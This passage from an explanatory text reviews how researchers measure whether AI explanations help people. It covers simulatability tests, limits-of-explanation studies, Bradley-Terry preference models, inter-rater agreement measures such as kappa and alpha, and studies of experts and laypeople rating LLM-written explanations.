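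Perceived understanding can also lag behind tested comprehension. Rong and colleagues reviewed a study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions. Showing people the algorithm's inner workings improved their scores on a comprehension test but didn't significantly change how well they thought they understood it. A researcher who had only asked people to rate their own understanding would have concluded that the explanation failed.

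### Simulatability

Researchers usually test whether people understand a model by having them predict what it will do. How well people can do this is called simulatability, and studies commonly measure it in two ways.

A test of forward simulatability asks about new cases:

1. Participants study some loan applications along with the model's decisions.
2. They predict the model's decisions on new applications.
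3. They study the first set again, this time with an explanation of each decision.
4. They predict the decisions on new applications again. They don't get explanations for these, because an explanation of a refusal would give the answer away.

A test of counterfactual simulatability asks about a changed version of a case that participants have already seen:

1. Participants see one application and the model's decision, such as a refusal of the 48-month loan.
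2. The researchers change a detail, such as the length of the loan, and run the model on the new version.
3. Participants predict the model's new decision, with or without an explanation of the original one.

In both tests, the explanation's contribution is the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

If people predict 60% of a model's decisions correctly without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. Accuracy with the explanation means little by itself, because if a model approves 90% of applications, anyone who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model.

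A participant has to predict what the model will do, even when the model is wrong. A loan officer who thinks the model refused an application by mistake should still predict another refusal if the model is likely to repeat the mistake.

Explanations have often failed to improve comprehension. According to Rong and colleagues, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested several methods that predate LLM explanations, and only LIME applied to tabular data helped people predict a model's behaviour. Others, including Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, found improvements from feature attributions and explanations that describe what would change the output.

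### Predicting GPT-4's answers

The question is more pressing for LLM self-explanations because nobody can be sure they are faithful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with both people and LLM judges, whereas their other study of self-explanations used only an LLM as the reader. The 28 human participants were student volunteers, from bachelor's to PhD level. Most used LLMs often, and they were generally interested in AI research.

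Participants saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The follow-up was whether they could if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

In the second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. In this case, the explanation gave the different shapes and weights as a reason, which suggests that GPT-4 would now answer yes. But it also mentioned that the game would probably damage the Oscars, which suggests that GPT-4 would answer no again.

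The researchers created seven sets of follow-ups to 50 original questions. Three LLMs each produced one set. The researchers made the other four, one each by reversing an assumption (as with the Oscars), adding background facts, replacing a key word with a related one, and changing a word such as "all" to "some".

| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
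|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | +0.01 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Assumption reversed | 0.36 | 0.40 | +0.04 |
| Facts added | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Key word replaced | 0.76 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Quantity or degree changed | 0.82 | 0.84 | +0.02 |
| **Overall** | **0.614** | **0.634** | **+0.020** |

People's average confidence that they could predict GPT-4's answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose by only two percentage points.

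Hong and Roth claim in their abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". The table doesn't support this for humans. Human accuracy fell for one type of question, stayed the same for another and rose by one point for a third. Each row covers 100 predictions, so even the largest gain is six more correct answers. Hong and Roth report no significance tests for these changes. In the body of the paper, they describe the improvements as modest and uneven, which is a fairer summary.

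Accuracy was also low. In the full question set, the models gave the same answer to the follow-up as to the original question about 54% of the time, averaged over the seven types. If the 50 selected questions were typical, someone who always predicted the same answer would therefore score about 54%. On the reversed assumptions, participants did worse than a coin toss, so they must have had a mistaken idea of how GPT-4 responds to such questions, and the explanation did very little to correct it.

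Participants' written reasons help to show why. Explanations were useful when they stated a rule that also covered the follow-up. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to work out what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed a lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, participants had to guess. Some explanations misled them. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

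The two-phase design can't separate the effects of explanations and practice. Everyone answered without explanations first, then saw the same questions again with them. By then they had already thought about each question and become used to predicting GPT-4. Even the two-point gain and part of the rise in confidence could come from this practice. But if people were tired or bored by the second phase, the explanations may have helped more than the measured gain.

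A control group that answered the questions twice without explanations would have shown how much participants improve from repetition alone. Researchers could then have subtracted that improvement from the improvement of the group that saw explanations. Alternatively, they could have given each participant explanations for a random half of the questions and asked each question only once.

The LLM judges seemed to benefit much more. With GPT-4's explanations, the accuracy of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, rose by about 17 points on average. But the humans had to choose yes or no, while the judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as an error. Much of GPT-4.1's gain came from declining less often once it had an explanation. If it had guessed at random whenever it declined, its gain would have been about 9 points.

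The judges' predictions also differed from the participants'. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker judge, matched the human predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 matched them about 57% of the time on average in both phases. Random guesses would match about half the time, so neither judge was good at predicting how these participants would answer.

### Questions an explanation can't answer

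In a simulatability test, a reader who draws an unjustified conclusion from an explanation gets full marks if the conclusion happens to be true. To find out whether people recognise an explanation's limits, researchers have to include questions that the explanation can't answer and offer "can't tell from the explanation" as a response.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured comprehension in 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw four kinds of explanation of a model that predicted disease risk. For each kind, they marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one of the statements but not the other.

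A plot of how two health measures affected the prediction was the easiest to read. With the plot, 85% of people correctly judged the statement that the explanation settled, compared with 68% for a chart of each feature's overall importance and 53% for a text about which changes would alter the result. People were best at spotting the limits of the text, but only 39% did so. An explanation that is easy to read may give people less reason to ask what is missing from it.

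Participants who missed an explanation's limits were more confident in their answers than those who noticed them, and the difference was significant for two of the four kinds of explanation. Participants with more education did somewhat better on both kinds of statement.

These scores are low partly because participants underused the "Cannot infer" option. It was correct for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. Some may have suspected that a statement claimed more than they could infer but still felt they ought to give a definite answer, as people do in most tests.

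Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, looked at how these errors arise. They interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. An applicant called Alex had asked for a higher credit limit, and a model had given him a score of 31 out of 100, when he needed 50. The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time:

- a SHAP chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered Alex's score
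- a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest set of changes that would get him approved
- individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how his score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same

Participants generally read correctly what each explanation contained. When they needed information it lacked, they usually filled the gap with an assumption without noticing. All nine participants took the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important that factor was to Alex's score. Seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Four used the SHAP chart to decide how changing a factor would affect the score, and one of them reasoned that if a factor had counted against Alex, its value must be too low. But a factor such as the share of available credit already used could easily count against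 Alex because its value is too high.

More information didn't reliably help. When the interviewees saw all three explanations together, they tended to rely on their favourite and treat the others as confirmation of what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation also left many errors uncorrected, because it never told people why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

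Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot on GPT-5.1 that did tell them, and tested it with 316 people online. Each participant saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves, under one of three conditions:

- **Explanation only:** the chart or curves with a short description.
- **Limits explained:** a chatbot that told people when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why.
- **Limits explained, plus a suitable explanation:** the full version, which also showed people an explanation that could answer it.

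After practising with the chatbot on two applicants, participants answered ten questions about two new applicants without it. Every question had the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was correct for six of the ten.

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits explained | Limits explained, plus a suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, within its scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
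| SHAP chart, outside its scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, outside their scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For ICE questions within the explanation's scope, accuracy with the full chatbot was 13.4 points higher than with the explanation only.

People who spent several minutes hearing about an explanation's limits seem to have learned to tell which questions it could answer. They did better on those questions, whereas they would have done worse if they had only started choosing "cannot tell" more often.

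Both parts of the correction appear to have contributed. Telling people why an explanation couldn't answer their question raised out-of-scope accuracy by 18 to 21 points, and adding a suitable explanation raised it by another 16 to 26. But no group in the experiment got the suitable explanation without hearing about the limits, so the evidence that a suitable explanation alone wouldn't be enough comes from the nine interviews.

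The comparison with the explanation-only group probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. Chatbot users spent six or seven minutes asking questions. Before they began, the instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and suggested questions that pointed to its limits. The explanation-only group never saw those instructions and had no comparable practice. The comparison between the two chatbot groups is fairer because both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time.

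Participants also rated how easy the explanation was to understand. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the conditions, although out-of-scope accuracy more than doubled for SHAP charts and more than tripled for ICE curves, so the ratings alone wouldn't have shown the improvement.

The problem also occurs without trick questions. When participants could ask the chatbot anything, about 78% of their questions were outside the scope of the explanation they were shown (an LLM classified the questions, so the figure is approximate). An applicant who gets a letter refusing a loan will probably want to know what to change, and they can't learn that from a narrated attribution. The LLM could add a sentence to the letter stating this limit, but these experiments used a chatbot to explain charts and curves and didn't test whether such a sentence would be enough.

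### Fitting the order to the reader

In the studies so far, everyone in a given condition received the same explanation. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested whether people understand an explanation better when its sentences are ordered to suit them personally.

First, 122 people wrote freely about four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan and a meal-kit delivery service. Each offer came with six kinds of information, including price, travel or access, and availability. Software then built a profile of each person by estimating which kinds they wrote about, how prominently, and which they tended to mention together.

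Later, the same people read recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation had an explanation of six fixed sentences, one for each kind of information, and only the order varied. Someone who had written mostly about price would see the price sentence first. If they had often mentioned price and travel together, the travel sentence would come next.

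Every participant saw four kinds of order, each with a different recommendation. After reading the explanation, they could no longer see it. They then said whether they would accept the recommendation, answered two multiple-choice questions about the information, and rated their understanding.

| Basis for the order | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood | Would accept the recommendation |
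|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own profile | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's profile | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average profile of everyone else | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| An LLM's choice, given the reader's own profile | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

Readers scored significantly higher on comprehension tests with their own profile than with each alternative. The comparison with another participant's profile is the most informative, because the same rule produced both orders and only the match with the reader differed. Acceptance didn't differ significantly between the conditions, so measuring only acceptance would have shown no benefit.

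Perceived understanding rose along with test scores this time, perhaps because people rated their understanding after answering the questions. In Hong and Roth's study, participants gave their confidence before each prediction and never learned whether they had been right.

A gain of more than 20 points is surprisingly large for rearranging six short sentences that people looked at for about 40 seconds. Some of the gain may come from memory, since participants answered without the text. A familiar order could help people recall a price without helping them understand what it means for their plans. The advantage was about as large for questions that required combining two pieces of information, but those also depended on remembering both. Leaving the text on the screen while participants answer would show how much of the effect is comprehension.

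The LLM result is an even less certain guide to current systems, because the model was Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and it only arranged sentences that the researchers had written. The model did better than the reader's own profile on the concert recommendation (78.3% against 73.4%), perhaps by chance.

The average profile, the condition most relevant to tailoring explanations to stakeholder groups, did no better than the profile of a randomly assigned participant who spoke the same language. If people differ this much in how they take in information, a single version for "lay users" could suit few of them. Munduku and Negre also cite Robert Nimmo and colleagues, who found that few of the personal characteristics they studied were related to how well people actually understood a system that gave explanations.

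However, the average came from everyone else in the study, whatever their job or expertise. Doctors may look for similar things in an explanation, so an order based on other doctors might work nearly as well as a personal one. To test this, the study needed another condition, in which each reader saw an order based on the average profile of their own stakeholder group.

A group version would also be much easier to set up, because a personal profile took four pieces of writing from each reader. A company might be able to collect these from employees who use its system every day, but a bank is unlikely to get them from someone applying for one loan. Order is also only one thing to tailor, and a personal order can't help a reader who doesn't know what a technical term means. For that problem, the reader's education or profession may still be the best available guide.

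## Measuring preference

Unlike a comprehension question, a preference question has no correct answer. For example, an applicant who prefers a friendly letter about their refused loan to a chart isn't wrong. Researchers can still get a misleading result, because the result depends on how they ask, whom they ask and how far those people agree.

### Four ways to ask

| Method | What the participant does | How ties arise | Main weakness |
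|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | Scores each explanation, for example from 1 to 5 | Two explanations get the same score | People use the scale differently |
| Paired choice | Picks the better of two | Only if there is a "no preference" option | Doesn't show how much better |
| Full ranking | Puts three or more in order | Only if the rules allow equal ranks | Takes effort, and hides whether all are poor |
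| Open interview | Says what they liked and why | The participant can say they are undecided | Answers are hard to count and compare |

Ratings and choices can give different impressions of the same texts. If two letters differ only by one clumsy sentence, most people might give both 4 out of 5, but nearly everyone would choose the better one if they had to pick. The choices alone could make this small difference look large. A forced choice also produces a winner even when both letters are bad.

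A full ranking of three explanations gives researchers three pairwise comparisons from each participant. Asking only for a favourite is easier but doesn't show how the other two compare. In *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), four machine-learning experts picked the most helpful of three feature attributions for a language model's answer. Of their choices, 64% went to the version in which a person had decided how to group the words, and 28% and 8% went to two automatic versions. An explanation that everyone ranked second would score 0% in such a count, so the 8% version may not have been the least liked.

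Interviews can show what people had in mind when they answered. For example, they may have been judging a recommended film as well as its explanation.

Participants who have no preference but must choose an explanation pick at random, which pulls the result towards 50%. A "no preference" option avoids this, but some people use it far more readily than others. People may also favour whichever explanation they read first or last, so researchers usually randomise the order to prevent any explanation from benefiting overall. Randomising does not control for length, which stays the same whatever the order.

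### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn many paired choices into one scale, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each explanation gets a score $a$, and the probability that someone chooses explanation $i$ over explanation $j$ is

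$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\exp(a_i) + \exp(a_j)}$$

Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can set one score to zero. Two explanations with equal scores each win half the time. An explanation that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 2 points wins 88% of the time.

Suppose 90 people each compare two explanations of the refused loan, with 30 people for each pair:

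| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Wins the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against template | 20 of 30 | 18.8 |
| Template against chart | 20 of 30 | 18.8 |
| Letter against chart | 21 of 30 | 22.2 |

The letter won 41 times, the template 30 and the chart 19. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. When every pair is compared equally often, these scores make each explanation's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If the template's score is set to 0, the letter gets 0.52 and the chart −0.52. The letter should then beat the template 62.7% of the time and the chart 73.9% of the time. With 30 comparisons per pair, its predicted total is 30 × (0.627 + 0.739), or about 41 wins, which matches the observed total.

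Researchers can extend the model to handle ties. Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis (2009), in *Accounting for Individual Differences in Bradley-Terry Models by Means of Recursive Partitioning*, use a version by Roger Davidson. Writing $\pi$ for $\exp(a)$, it gives

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \nu\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu = 1$, two equally good explanations tie a third of the time. If one has four times the strength of the other, they tie 29% of the time, and the stronger one wins 57%.

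Another extension adds a term for position. CRAN's *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to a software package, illustrates it with baseball, where playing at home multiplied a team's odds of winning by 1.35. If the explanation on the left had the same advantage, it would win 57.5% of choices between two equally good texts. Researchers could add a term for length in the same way, but only if length varies within each type of explanation. If the LLM's text is always the longer one, researchers can't separate a preference for LLM texts from a preference for long ones.

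Another problem with the model is that an explanation's best-fitting score is infinite when it wins every comparison, which happens easily with five or ten experts. The software can compute a corrected estimate that stays finite.

A more basic problem is that the model assumes a consistent order of preference. People might choose the letter over the template for its tone, the template over the chart for its brevity, and the chart over the letter for its detail. If the preferred explanation in each pair wins 20 of 30 comparisons, all three have 30 wins and the same score, so the model predicts an even split for every pair. Researchers should compare the predictions with the actual results for each pair before reporting the scores.

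### When groups want different things

Suppose ten experts and ten laypeople each choose between explanations A and B. Eight experts choose A, but only two laypeople do. Pooling the results gives A a 50% share, which suggests that people have no preference, even though the two groups prefer opposite explanations. The pooled share also depends on recruitment. With the same ten experts and 30 laypeople choosing A at the same rate as before, it would fall to 35%.

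Fitting the model separately gives A a lead of 1.39 points among experts and a deficit of 1.39 among laypeople. To test whether the groups really have different scores, researchers can compare how well two versions of the model fit:

1. Fit one set of scores to everyone. Here the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability of the observed choices) is 20 × ln 0.5 = −13.86.
2. Fit separate scores to each group. The log-likelihood is 2 × (8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2) = −10.01.
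3. Double the improvement, which gives 7.71.
4. Compare this with a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are (number of groups − 1) × (number of explanations − 1), which is 1 here.

The p-value is about 0.005, but this test is approximate. Fisher's exact test is safer for such small groups and gives a p-value of 0.023, so the groups probably differ.

The calculation assumes that each person chooses once, but Strobl and colleagues describe a test for people who make many choices. It fits one set of scores to everyone, adds up how far each person's choices depart from it, and checks whether those departures vary with age, gender or some other attribute. They applied it to 192 people who had judged the attractiveness of six contestants on a German modelling show. Preferences differed between men and women (p = 0.02), but the evidence for a difference by age was stronger (p < 0.001),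 and the best age at which to divide the sample was 52. Comparing only men and women would have missed the age difference. In a study of explanations, the attributes could include job, education and a tested AI-literacy score, and the results might show that the usual split between experts and laypeople isn't the most important one.

Researchers can compare preferences across groups only by attributes they have recorded. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between two options alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that researchers need rankings of three or more options to do so.

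Some versions of the model treat disagreement as carelessness. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares methods that estimate each rater's reliability and give less weight to inconsistent raters. This weighting makes sense when there is a right answer, but in a preference study with 80 experts and 20 laypeople, it could reduce the laypeople's influence because they want something different.

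Pairwise choices can also hide how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose 80% of readers slightly prefer the letter, by 0.8 points, and would choose it 69% of the time. The other 20% strongly prefer the chart, by 4 points, and would choose the letter 2% of the time. The letter wins 56% of choices, although the average score favours the chart by 0.16 points. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that asking each person once may not reveal the option with the highest average score, however many people take part. They prove that repeating the comparison with the same person can solve this, and that the number of repeats needed grows slowly as the gap between the averages shrinks. But their proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, and a reader who remembers their first answer will probably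 give it again.

### Experts and laypeople rate the same replies

Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate the same explanations on the same scales. The material came from real conversations in which people questioned a system about a loan decision or a diabetes risk score, and the system answered with templates. For 20 of these questions, the researchers also had an OpenAI model (the paper names both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) write a reply using the same underlying explanation.

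Participants saw the two replies side by side in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they agreed that each reply was coherent, plausible, useful and factually correct, then said which they preferred. They were instructed to count any information not in the supplied context as incorrect, however plausible it seemed.

| Average rating | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: LLM |
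|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and laypeople both rated the LLM's replies significantly higher than the templates for coherence, plausibility and usefulness, but experts rated them significantly lower for factual correctness. According to the abstract, laypeople rated the replies as more accurate than the templates, but that difference was small and not significant (p = 0.42).

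On average, experts and laypeople rated the accuracy of the LLM's replies almost equally, at 3.82 and 3.79. These averages don't support the tentative conclusion by Feustel and colleagues that experts judge the accuracy of LLM replies more harshly. Experts rated the templates almost a full point higher than laypeople did. They were clearly harsher only on the SHAP replies, and they rated the LLM's replies based on similar past cases or background knowledge as more accurate than laypeople did.

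The SHAP replies also account for much of the experts' preference for the templates on accuracy. Without those replies, the gap would shrink from 0.72 points to about 0.44. The researchers had flipped the usual axis of the SHAP chart so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The prompt explained this, but the LLM sometimes interpreted the chart in the usual way and got the direction wrong.

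Laypeople also rated the LLM's SHAP replies as less accurate on average than the templates, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.093). They still preferred the LLM's replies. In their comments, participants often mentioned the replies' fluency, tone and clarity, and some called them more insightful or engaging.

Several problems limit the study. The templates were sometimes technical and less polished, so people may have just been choosing the better writing. Some SHAP charts failed to display and other ratings were missing, so the researchers had extra people rate parts of the material. Only three experts and four laypeople rated all 20 dialogues. The laypeople came from the researchers' personal networks. The significance tests also treat repeated ratings by the same person as independent.

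### Measuring agreement

A group's average rating is most useful when its members broadly agree. If half the experts rate a reply 5 and half rate it 2, the average of 3.5 describes none of them, which is the same problem that comes from pooling ratings across groups.

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

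$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater chose each option as often as they actually did, but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two doctors compare 100 pairs of explanations and agree on 70. If each picks the LLM's text 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.38. If each picks it 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.06. The doctors agree equally often in both cases, so kappa can be low because both strongly favor the same source.

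Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It averages agreement over all pairs of raters and estimates chance from how often the whole panel used each answer. Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing ratings, and on a scale it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5.

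Feustel and colleagues calculated alpha for the three raters in each group who agreed most, which tends to raise it. The effect was probably small, since so few people had rated everything. Alpha was 0.56 among experts and 0.42 among laypeople for usefulness, and between 0.34 and 0.49 for coherence and plausibility. For factual correctness it was only 0.02 among experts and 0.04 among laypeople.

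So even the most consistent experts hardly agreed on which replies were accurate, perhaps partly because they rated most replies as accurate, leaving little variation to agree about. On the SHAP replies, where they saw more errors, their alpha was 0.30. The experts' average ratings still suggest that the LLM made more mistakes than the templates, but their individual ratings don't reliably identify which replies contained those mistakes.

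Raters can disagree because they answer carelessly or because their tastes differ. Asking the same person twice helps separate these causes. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people compared AI-generated videos and agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, an alpha of only 0.27. One of them judged all 750 pairs a second time and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If the others were as consistent, most of the disagreement came from differences in taste. Most preference studies of explanations could repeat a handful of items this way with little extra time.

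### Four clinicians and a majority vote

A majority vote can hide much of the variation between evaluators, as four clinicians' judgements of LLM-written explanations show. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that explains predictions about intensive-care patients through clinical concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, and compared it with a standard attribution method that picks out individual measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a text from each method's output, and the four clinicians, all experienced specialists, compared the two texts for 50 patients, in random order.

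Each cell below gives the number of patients for whom the clinician preferred the new method, then the number for whom they preferred the standard one, with ties in brackets.

| | Identifies clinical concepts | Useful for next steps | Faithful to the method's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 38–8 (4) | 24–5 (21) | 3–2 (45) |
| Clinician 2 | 30–20 (0) | 22–22 (6) | 21–29 (0) |
| Clinician 3 | 30–3 (17) | 23–15 (12) | 14–13 (23) |
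| Clinician 4 | 36–9 (5) | 25–10 (15) | 6–3 (41) |
| Majority vote | 39–4 (7) | 23–9 (18) | 4–4 (42) |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

The majority favoured the new method on the first two questions, although agreement between clinicians (kappa) was close to zero on the first and low on the second. On the first question, all four clinicians favoured it overall, so the group's preference describes each of them, but they disagreed about which patients were exceptions. On the second, one clinician was split 22–22, so "clinicians find it more useful" would be inaccurate for that clinician.

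The third column is the most misleading. A majority vote of 42 ties suggests that the clinicians saw no difference in faithfulness, but one of them never declared a tie and slightly preferred the standard method. Davidson's formula would fit these raters badly because it uses a single $\nu$ for everyone.

Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to these different habits with ties. They note that when neither of two clinicians chose a tie on the first question, the two agreed 68% of the time. But a rough calculation from each clinician's totals suggests that they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance. Ties therefore explain only part of the low agreement, and the clinicians agreed little about which patients each method suited.

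The first question also favoured the new method, which was built to identify groups of related changes, because it asked whether a text did this instead of listing individual abnormalities. Claude's instructions limited each text to 150 words, but their lengths could still differ. In one example, which used a different standard method, the new method's text was about 155 words long and the standard method's was about 125.

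### Ranking three explanations

Rankings have their own trap, which Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, illustrate well. Their system judges whether a claim is true and explains why it is uncertain, by pointing to places where the evidence agrees or conflicts. They recruited 12 native English speakers online, and each ranked three explanations for 10 claims. All three texts came from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model:

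- **Baseline:** the prompt asked the model to find the important agreements and conflicts itself.
- **CLUE:** the researchers' method found the relevant passages first and put them in the prompt.
- **CLUE with steering:** the method also directed the model's attention to those passages while it wrote.

To reduce bias, the researchers labelled the texts only A, B and C, shuffled them for every claim and removed people who failed attention checks. They let participants give two nearly identical explanations the same rank, but encouraged them in the instructions to choose an order.

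| Criterion | Baseline's share of first places | Average rank: baseline | Average rank: CLUE | Average rank: CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.1% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Non-redundancy | 25.2% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | 29.0% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | 32.5% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Sun and colleagues report that CLUE explanations ranked first 67% to 78% of the time, about twice as often as the baseline. Because two of the three explanations were CLUE explanations, random ranking would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. The 67.8% result for overall quality therefore shows almost no sign of a preference. The results for the other criteria, especially non-redundancy, are somewhat better.

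The average ranks avoid this problem because they treat each version separately. They favour CLUE on every criterion, but by small margins, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. The researchers also see a mild trade-off between the two versions, because the one with steering scored higher on automatic tests of faithfulness, while people ranked the one without it slightly higher for overall quality. But the difference in quality ranking amounts to two places over 120 rankings, which is far too small to support a trade-off.

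A standard way to analyse such data is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the favourite of all three and then the better of the remaining two:

$$P(i, j, k) = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\exp(a_i)+\exp(a_j)+\exp(a_k)} \times \frac{\exp(a_j)}{\exp(a_j)+\exp(a_k)}$$

If all three explanations have equal scores, each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The model assumes that adding a third explanation doesn't change the relative odds of choosing between the first two. Fang and colleagues note that critics consider this assumption too restrictive. It is doubtful here because two similar CLUE texts would tend to split the first-place rankings between them. A simpler design would have compared the baseline with one version at a time.

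Kendall's W is a common measure of agreement between rankings, and runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Sun and colleagues calculated it for five criteria in four sets of claims. The values ranged from 0.002 to 0.494, and 16 of the 20 were below 0.1. They attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and to individual differences. Another possibility is that the three texts were too alike for people to have firm preferences.

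### When people prefer the less accurate explanation

Laypeople in Feustel and colleagues' study preferred LLM replies about SHAP values that experts rated at 2.35 for accuracy. A bank that followed this preference could tell applicants that a factor had counted against them when it had helped. An applicant might then change the wrong thing before reapplying and would be unlikely to notice the error.

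The accurate templates weren't a good solution either. Experts rated their usefulness at 2.94 and laypeople at 2.49, and an accurate reply does little good if people can't use it. Some participants found a relatable reply with a few flaws more helpful than a correct but dry one. But people's sense that a reply helped them is weak evidence that it did. In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, people most often called an explanation helpful when it came from a model that had no access to the reasoning it was supposed to explain.

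A sensible approach is to check accuracy first and use preference to choose among the texts that pass. For narrated attributions, researchers can check each statement against the SHAP values, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, without relying on ratings. Readers are then the best judges of tone, length and layout, and each stakeholder group can have its own version.

Fluent text can still be accurate. When the replies drew on written background knowledge, experts rated the LLM's accuracy at 4.60 and the templates' at 4.52. The flipped chart probably caused the SHAP errors, and giving the model plainly labelled numbers might have prevented many of them.

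The standard for accuracy is harder to set. Rounding 17.6 points to "about 18" does no harm. An applicant may not need to hear about a factor that barely mattered, although a developer looking for a fault might. Reversing the direction of a factor's effect would mislead both. Researchers can't check self-explanations against SHAP values, so they have less reason to rely on preference. They can at least test whether the preferred explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

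## What small samples can and cannot show

Much of the evidence on how experts respond to LLM-generated explanations comes from very small samples. Yeo and colleagues had four clinicians, Spitzer and colleagues had five AI experts, and Feustel and colleagues had nine. Samples this small can show that an explanation misleads somebody, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people it misleads or whether doctors and patients respond to it differently.

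### Why samples are small

Studies that need experts are often small because experts are scarce, busy and expensive. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 34.5 participants across 82 studies. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those named sample size as a limitation. In the reviewers' experience, suitable participants are hard to find in healthcare, and online recruitment sites are expensive or not always trustworthy.

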